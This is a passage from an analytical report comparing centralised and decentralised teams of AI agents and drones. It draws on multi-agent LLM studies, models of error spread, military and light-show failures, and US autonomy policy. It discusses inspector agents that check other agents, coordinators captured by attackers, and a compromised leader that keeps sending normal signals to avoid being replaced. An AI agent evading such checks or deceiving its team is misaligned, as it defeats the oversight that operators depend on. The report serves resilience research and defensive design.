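The mix of tasks may also have helped the hierarchical teams. Errors reduced performance most in programming, by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat ones did only programming, while both hierarchical systems did all four tasks. If the averages give each system equal weight, programming accounts for five eighths of the linear and flat results but a quarter of the hierarchical ones. One of the flat systems also had just two agents, so no majority could outvote the faulty one.

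Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies: instructing every agent to challenge the messages it received, and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. Together, these recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance in the two most vulnerable systems, one linear and one flat. The inspector is a kind of centre because it reads everyone's messages, but agents can challenge one another without a central coordinator.

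### How much is a central check worth?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team. In independent teams, the agents had no contact and the system combined their answers. In centralised teams, they worked through an orchestrator, and in decentralised teams, they exchanged messages as peers. Hybrid teams had both an orchestrator and contact between peers. The study covered 260 configurations on six benchmarks, with the same prompts, tools and computing budgets for each structure.

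Independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams, where the orchestrator could check the work before combining it. The independent agents never communicated, so these figures don't directly compare central control with a collective. But Kim and colleagues also report that structures without central checking tend to spread errors more.

No structure was best at every task. Central coordination improved performance on financial reasoning by 80.8% over a single agent. Decentralised teams did well at web browsing, with a gain of 9.2%. On tasks that required planning a sequence of steps, every type of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent.

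Jha's briefing cites a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues as evidence that current multi-agent systems adapt poorly. That paper appears to be the same study, so one of DARPA's sources also shows a benefit of central checking.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) explains this benefit with a simple model. Each of n agents does a separate subtask and makes an error with probability p, independently of the others. The team fails if any error reaches the final result. If a central agent catches a share d of the errors, the chance of failure is

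F = 1 − [1 − p(1 − d)]^n.

With ten agents and p = 2%, the team fails 18.3% of the time without a check and 4.9% of the time if the central agent catches 75% of errors. This 3.7-fold reduction is close to the 3.9-fold difference between Kim and colleagues' two figures. The match is only suggestive, because they measured errors in the agents' working records, which may not follow this formula.

The model leaves out the danger that worries DARPA. Suppose there is also a probability c that the central agent fails or falls to an attacker, and that this always ruins the mission. The chance of failure becomes

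c + (1 − c) × 4.9%.

If c is 5%, the team fails 9.6% of the time, which is much better than having no check. If c is 20%, it fails 23.9% of the time, which is worse than having no check. The break-even value of c is about 14%. A central check could therefore make sense for a relief team whose coordinator runs in a secure data centre, but not for drones in a war, where the enemy is looking for the coordinator.

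Peers that caught 75% of one another's errors would achieve the same 4.9% without depending on a coordinator. But they would need to exchange more messages, and each would have less information than a coordinator for recognising errors.

### When the hub spreads the error

A central agent that forwards information without checking it can make matters worse. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors quickly spread through teams with a hub or many links, and built up more slowly in a decentralised team. In the early stages, its model of this process is approximately

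s(t+1) = [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t).

Here s(t) lists how likely each agent is to hold the error at time t, A is the matrix of links, and I is the identity matrix. β measures how easily the error crosses a link, and δ how quickly agents get rid of it. The error grows if

β ρ(A) > δ,

where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. For 20 agents with two-way links, it is 2 in a ring, 4.4 in a star with one agent at the centre, and 19 if everyone is linked to everyone else. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, an error would die out in the ring but grow in the other two. A team without a centre is therefore not automatically safer, because a fully connected group of peers can spread errors faster than a hub.

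This is consistent with the results on central checking, because a hub that corrects errors has a higher δ than one that only passes them on. The same layout can therefore contain an error or spread it, depending on whether the hub corrects errors.

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) studied faults in messages rather than in agents. Flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential teams and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. The flat teams had a second, direct route that already carried the evidence later agents needed, while the other teams lost their only route. The advantage came from the spare route, which a designer could also add to a team with a coordinator. A spare route would not help if the fault damaged the evidence before the routes separated.

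The spare route also did little to prevent silent failures, which nobody noticed. In a matched set of runs, flat teams failed 32.1% of the time and the others about 95%. But silent failures made up 51.6% of the flat teams' failures and only about 18% of the others', so roughly 17% of runs under every structure ended in a silent failure.

### Do the two sides measure the same thing?

The main example of a successful decentralised team in Jha's briefing is AgentNet, which Yang and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. AgentNet outperformed three other systems, including MetaGPT, with both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-turbo as the underlying model. Jha cites this as evidence that decentralised coordination can beat scripted workflows.

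Higher performance doesn't show that a team can survive the loss of a member. Outperforming MetaGPT also doesn't show that peers do better than a team with an active overseer, because Huang and colleagues classify MetaGPT as linear, the structure that was least resilient to a faulty agent.

| Evidence | What went wrong | What did better |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One worker made mistakes | A hierarchy with a healthy overseer |
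| Kim and colleagues | Agents made ordinary mistakes | Central checking, compared with no contact |
| *From Spark to Fire* | An error spread between agents | Decentralised communication |
| *When Messages Go Wrong* | Messages were faulty | A flat team with a spare route |
| AgentNet | Nothing deliberate | Decentralised coordination, compared with scripted workflows |

DARPA is mainly concerned about the central coordinator failing, while Huang et al. and Kim et al. measured errors that a working coordinator can catch, so both sides could be right. Neither study shows what happens when the coordinator crashes or an attacker takes it over. AgentNet's higher scores do not show how well its agents catch one another's mistakes.

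A fair test would give a team with a central coordinator and a team of peers the same models, tasks and computing budget, including the same budget for checking work. Researchers would make a worker faulty in some runs and crash or corrupt the coordinator in others. In the team of peers, which has no coordinator, they could target the peer that handles the most messages. If the coordinated team did better with a faulty worker and worse with a faulty coordinator, the choice of structure would depend on which fault was more likely. If the peers did as well in both cases, the advantage that Huang and colleagues found would come from checking rather than from having a coordinator.

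### Leaders that a team can replace

A team can have a coordinator without depending permanently on the same one. The call for Jha's programme allows elected leaders and temporary hierarchies, provided the team adapts quickly and needs no fixed central authority. Bidders asked about agents that become coordinators spontaneously, and about teams with local centres but no global one. DARPA ruled out neither, but it excluded designs that need a central, up-to-date record of the whole communication graph.

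Electing a new leader works well when the old one crashes, as it did for the simulated firefighting team in *MATE-BT*. A compromised leader is harder to replace because it can keep sending the regular signals whose absence would trigger an election.

Rotating leadership limits how long a bad leader stays in charge. Suppose four of 20 drones are compromised. If the team picks one permanent leader at random, there is a 20% chance that a compromised drone will lead the whole mission. If it instead picks a new leader at random for each of ten terms, there is an 89% chance that a compromised drone will lead at least one of them. Rotation therefore helps if the team can repair the damage from one bad term, but makes things worse if a single order can ruin the mission, for example by sending every lorry onto a flooded road.

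The other drones can reduce this danger by checking orders before following them. They could confirm that every sector has a drone and that no route uses a closed road, which is easier than making the plan themselves. Signed plans would also expose a leader that sends different versions to different drones. But these checks would not catch a leader that obeys all the rules while sending drones to the least urgent sectors first.

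Dividing a collective into groups with local leaders limits the damage from losing any one leader. If 100,000 agents form groups of 100, losing one leader directly affects only 0.1% of the collective. But an attacker who could identify the leaders, perhaps by their heavier radio traffic, could disrupt every group by disabling 1,000 agents, 1% of the total. A collective that can survive the random loss of a third of its agents might still fail under such an attack, unless the groups can elect new leaders faster than the attacker can find them.

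## What have military trials and combat shown?

Most of the evidence on how collectives fail comes from simulations and laboratories. Militaries have also tested groups of drones and boats outdoors, and both sides in Ukraine fly drones in huge numbers, but the published accounts vary greatly in quality. Independent investigators have the least reason to favour anyone. Defence ministries and manufacturers choose what to publish about their own trials, while journalists report failures that neither would announce, though often from unnamed sources. The most complete account of a large group failing comes from a civilian drone light show.

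### 427 drones in Victoria Harbour

On 14 July 2023, an operator launched 500 small quadcopters over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 of them fell into the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the government's accident investigator, drew on data from the aircraft, a recording of the pilot's screen and security-camera footage for its report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

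Each drone flew its own timed route without coordinating with the others. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, and at times flew only about 1.5 metres apart. One pilot supervised the swarm from a laptop, with a copilot's help.

The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. Before launch, the pilots measured wind of up to 14 knots (about 7 metres per second), but only at ground level, and the show would rise to 126 metres. The wind exceeded the limit shortly after launch and reached more than twice the limit over the show area. The laptop displayed the wind speed but gave no alarm, and neither pilot knew about the display.

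| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | The pilot starts the launch sequence |
| 15 seconds after the first take-off | 45 drones show errors, indicating that they are out of position |
| 30 seconds later | Another 78 drones are out of position |
| 18:31:11 | The swarm automatically starts moving to the show area |
| 18:31:43 | The pilot orders the drones to hold position but has not selected any |
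| 18:31:48 | A second order reaches every drone still connected |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | The laptop loses contact with almost 400 drones |

About a quarter of the swarm was therefore out of position before it left the launch area. Nothing in the program stopped the move.

The safety measures used for a single drone did not suit a swarm of 500. A drone in trouble can normally fly back to its launch point, but ordering the whole swarm back would probably have caused many collisions. The wind was too strong for the drones to hold position instead. A drone that crossed the boundary of the show area would turn back automatically, but if it stayed outside, its motors would shut down.

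The wind caused a common-mode failure, which reliability formulas based on independent failures leave out. It also led to contagion, because drones blown out of position hit others.

The ATSB ruled out satellite spoofing because the positions on the pilot's screen matched the camera footage. It also found that the pilot had an unusually high workload and was probably under pressure to go ahead. The operator now sends up single drones to measure the wind in the show area and has set several points at which the crew can stop a launch.

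In a similar loss since then, 89 drones hit the water or the ground during a display at Sydney Harbour on 25 May 2026 (ATSB, 2026). Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* quotes a witness who saw "cascading failures" and said a drone fell within metres of people. That description fits either contagion or a shared cause. The ATSB's summary lists the datalink in its classification of the accident but doesn't yet name a cause. It expects to finish its investigation by the end of the year.

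### Drone boats that stopped

In May 2025, the US Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, a safety stop that ended the exercise. The drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels, and personnel worked until 9 the next morning to tow them ashore. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* reproduces this account from a Wall Street Journal report published that November.

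The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American defence company Anduril. In a follow-up report that the Journal saw, four sailors accused the company of misguiding the military and warned that people could die unless the software was fixed immediately. The Navy said that the exercise had been handled safely. Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports the company's reply that a software fault had forced crews to tow "several" boats, and that engineers fixed it before testing resumed. These accounts do not make clear how many of the 30 boats stopped.

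Idling is a reasonable response when one boat receives a command it can't accept, but if the whole group idles at once, no boat is left to carry on the mission. The accounts don't include what was wrong with the inputs, so it's unclear whether the stop also prevented something worse.

In July 2025, a drone boat built by Saronic stalled during a Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software problem, a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies struck its side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision.

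Winfield and Nembrini expected working robots to steer around a dead one, but the collision shows that robots at sea don't always do so. Reuters doesn't report whether the moving boat had detected the stalled one or whether the two were exchanging positions, so sensing, communication or both may have failed.

Another BlackSea boat had capsized a support boat on 23 June, throwing its captain into the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the drone boat was under tow when someone accidentally sent a command that started its engine. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software.

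The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the companies supplying autonomy software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused the collision.

### Ukraine: many drones, many pilots

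Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Most depend on a continuous link to a human operator. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks that link, they crash or drift off course.

The drones work in groups. For example, a reconnaissance drone may find a target for bomber drones and for attack drones that explode on impact. But each drone in a typical mission has its own pilot, and other people watch the sensor feeds, prepare the explosives and decide whether to attack. Operating one attack drone takes three to six people. Ukrainian units also share a digital map called Delta, which helps them keep drones out of one another's way and distinguish friendly from enemy forces. Because people do most of the coordinating, these missions are poor evidence about collectives whose members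 coordinate by themselves.

Some drone functions no longer need a pilot, and software that recognises targets or assists navigation is already routine. CSIS is unclear about whether anyone has fielded a fully autonomous drone. It says nobody has, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later describes Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. Even if the later statement is right, a drone that can find its own target does not necessarily cooperate with other drones.

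Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reports that Anduril sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine early in the war. Four people familiar with the matter said the first model struggled against Russian electronic warfare. One person with direct knowledge said the company had misunderstood how terrain and satellite jamming could disrupt flight plans. Anduril replied that everyone was having problems with jamming at the time and that an updated model, delivered in December 2023, had solved them.

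Chomsky reports Anduril's own figure that electronic warfare left many drones with hit rates of only 10 to 15%. If each drone has a 10% chance of hitting its target, independently of the others, 29 drones have a 95% chance of at least one hit. But a jammer can stop all of them at once. If the average is 10% because jamming defeats every drone on nine days out of ten and every drone hits on the tenth, 29 drones have the same 10% chance on any given day as one drone.

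The Defense Innovation Unit tried to recreate Ukraine-like conditions in Alaska in June 2025. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that five companies brought drones and radios to a four-day trial in which simulated enemy systems tried to jam their navigation and control links. Several companies initially struggled to track targets and follow routes, although some had improved by the end. The problems came from both jamming and immature technology.

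Most of the companies were flying their systems outside a laboratory for the first time. Outdoor jamming tests are hard to arrange because they can disrupt other people's navigation and communications, so they need official approval. Albon's article describes difficulties with individual systems but doesn't report whether several drones stayed coordinated under jamming, which would be better evidence about a collective.

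### Eight aircraft and a radio-wave weapon

The British Army has run the most relevant official trial. In September 2026 Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, announced that the Army had successfully experimented with a drone swarm in a realistic military environment. Industry groups led by BlueBear and Applied Intuition had each supplied a version of the swarm. The Army has since completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight aircraft and plans more trials in 2026 and 2027.

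Dstl describes the system as being under "collective control", meaning that operators command the group rather than each aircraft. The announcement doesn't make clear how much the aircraft decide among themselves. It includes no success rate and no mention of lost aircraft, broken links or jamming. The trial shows that soldiers can operate a small swarm in the field, but not how resilient the swarm is.

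The British Army has also tested a radio-wave weapon against drone swarms. The weapon uses high-frequency radio waves to damage or disrupt a drone's electronics from up to 1 kilometre away (Ruitenberg, 2025, *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*). According to the Ministry of Defence, soldiers brought down two swarms in a single engagement, and the weapon disabled more than 100 drones across all its trials.

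The government says the weapon also works against drones that jamming can't stop, so radio silence wouldn't protect a swarm from it. Spare drones wouldn't help either if they flew within the same beam. Spreading the drones out might help, but longer distances weaken the links between them. The only source for these results is the ministry, which was paying for the weapon's development. The account doesn't include the size of either swarm or whether the drones coordinated with one another, so "swarm" may just mean several drones flying close together.

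### Two demonstrations by manufacturers

Companies have demonstrated groups that come closer to an agent collective. Business Standard reported in June 2026 on a field test near Delhi by Tashi Network, which makes coordination software, and the drone company DroneVerse. Each drone could communicate with all the others and kept a shared record of the mission. In a simulated search and rescue, one drone returned to base with a low battery and the others divided its area among themselves. In another scenario, reconnaissance drones found a target and sent a person a request for approval, and the group then carried out the rest of the mission by itself.

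Losing a drone to a low battery is one of the easiest failures to handle, because the drone can signal that it is leaving and the others have a record of exactly which area it has covered. A drone that crashes without warning, or that keeps sending reports while its camera is broken, would be a harder test.

The test area was also small, at 20,000 square metres (the area of a 200 by 100 metre rectangle), so the drones were probably never far apart. Direct contact between every pair becomes harder to maintain as a group grows, since eight drones have 28 possible links and 100 have 4,950. The companies plan to test larger formations, but the report doesn't give the number of drones in this test.

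Tashi's chief executive said the test had "proved" that the system keeps working when a link to a central controller fails. According to the article, the drones continue operating when some lose connectivity, but the only failure it describes in detail is the low battery. It mentions no independent observer.

L3Harris and Shield AI ran a test flight in which Green Wolf drones detected unknown radio emissions and shared their findings over a network, according to the Polish technology site Chip.pl. Shield AI's Hivemind software then calculated a safe zone and rerouted the drones that followed, without waiting for a person to analyse the signals.

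This could let one drone's discovery protect the rest from a jammer, but it could also let an enemy redirect drones with a decoy transmitter on the ground. The system is meant to reduce that danger by combining several drones' observations before identifying a signal, and to survive the loss of individual drones. The article doesn't report a test of either feature or give the number of aircraft.

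### No known enemy inside the group

The table compares the main cases. Ukraine is missing because it is a war with thousands of separate missions.

| Case | Vehicles | How they coordinated | What went wrong or changed | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne, 2023 | 500 | Fixed routes, one supervising pilot | Wind above the limit | Independent investigator |
| US Navy launch, May 2025 | 30 planned | Shared autonomy software, details unpublished | Boats idled | Press, citing a Navy report |
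| US Navy collision, July 2025 | At least 2 | Unclear | One boat stalled and another hit it | Press, with video and unnamed sources |
| Alaska, June 2025 | Number not given | Not described | Jamming and immature technology | Press, with named officials |
| British radio-wave trials, reported April 2025 | Over 100 in total | Not described | Damaged or disrupted electronics | Defence ministry |
| British Army swarm, 2026 | 8 | Operators command the group | Nothing reported | Government laboratory |
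| Delhi, 2026 | Number not given | Direct exchange between drones | One low battery | Manufacturers |
| L3Harris and Shield AI | Number not given | Shared detections and automatic rerouting | Unknown radio emissions | Manufacturers, through the technology press |

None of these accounts describes an adversary that controlled a member of the group. The jammers and the radio-wave weapon attacked from outside, so the trials provide no evidence on whether a real team would detect a captured drone, or how much damage its false reports would do.

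Militaries may have run such tests in secret. They have good reason not to publish the results, because an enemy could learn from them which attacks work. The Ukrainian armed forces declined to discuss Anduril's equipment with Reuters, citing laws on state secrets. The published record is therefore a poor guide to what militaries know. It probably overrepresents both successes, reported by organisations with something to promote, and dramatic failures, which the press reports without saying how many tests went well.

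A small swarm would be enough for a useful public test. Under the classical one-third limit, eight aircraft can in principle tolerate two compromised members even without signed messages. Evaluators could alter the software of one aircraft without telling the operators, fly the same search mission 30 times with that aircraft and 30 times without it, and publish every result. These 60 flights would usually be enough to detect a fall in the success rate from 90% to 60%. DARPA's DICE programme will include compromised agents, but only in simulation.

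### Rules for malfunction and lost contact

The main US rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. As of March 2026, its latest version dated from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, CSIS reports. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early October.

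The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires that testing give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has lost contact with its operator, it can't get that input and must end the attack.

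Under this general policy, losing contact is not in itself a reason to stop. Suppose eight armed drones have permission to attack military vehicles in a valley until 14:00, and their commander cancels the mission at 13:30. If the message reaches only five of them, the other three may continue for half an hour within their original limits. A shorter time limit would reduce that danger, but it would also make jamming a more effective way to end the mission.

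A drone that ends an attack could still hold position, fly home or serve as a relay for others, and the general policy doesn't prescribe which. The policy requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, and to give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions off. The department's ethical principles, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. Designers must also protect weapons against tampering and unauthorised interference, which would include the capture of a drone, but the policy doesn't specify how many compromised members a group must withstand.

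The directive doesn't cover unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to rescue drones or most light shows. In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, which similarly include the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The principles are general commitments and don't specify what a vehicle should do when its link fails.

Collectives also raise a question about what counts as one weapon. The directive treats a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. CSIS argues that the updated definition should explicitly include software that commands weapons, as well as drones and munitions. This could matter for a team in which one drone finds a target, a second confirms it and a third attacks. An inspector who examined each drone separately might conclude that none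 selects and engages targets alone, even though the team does.
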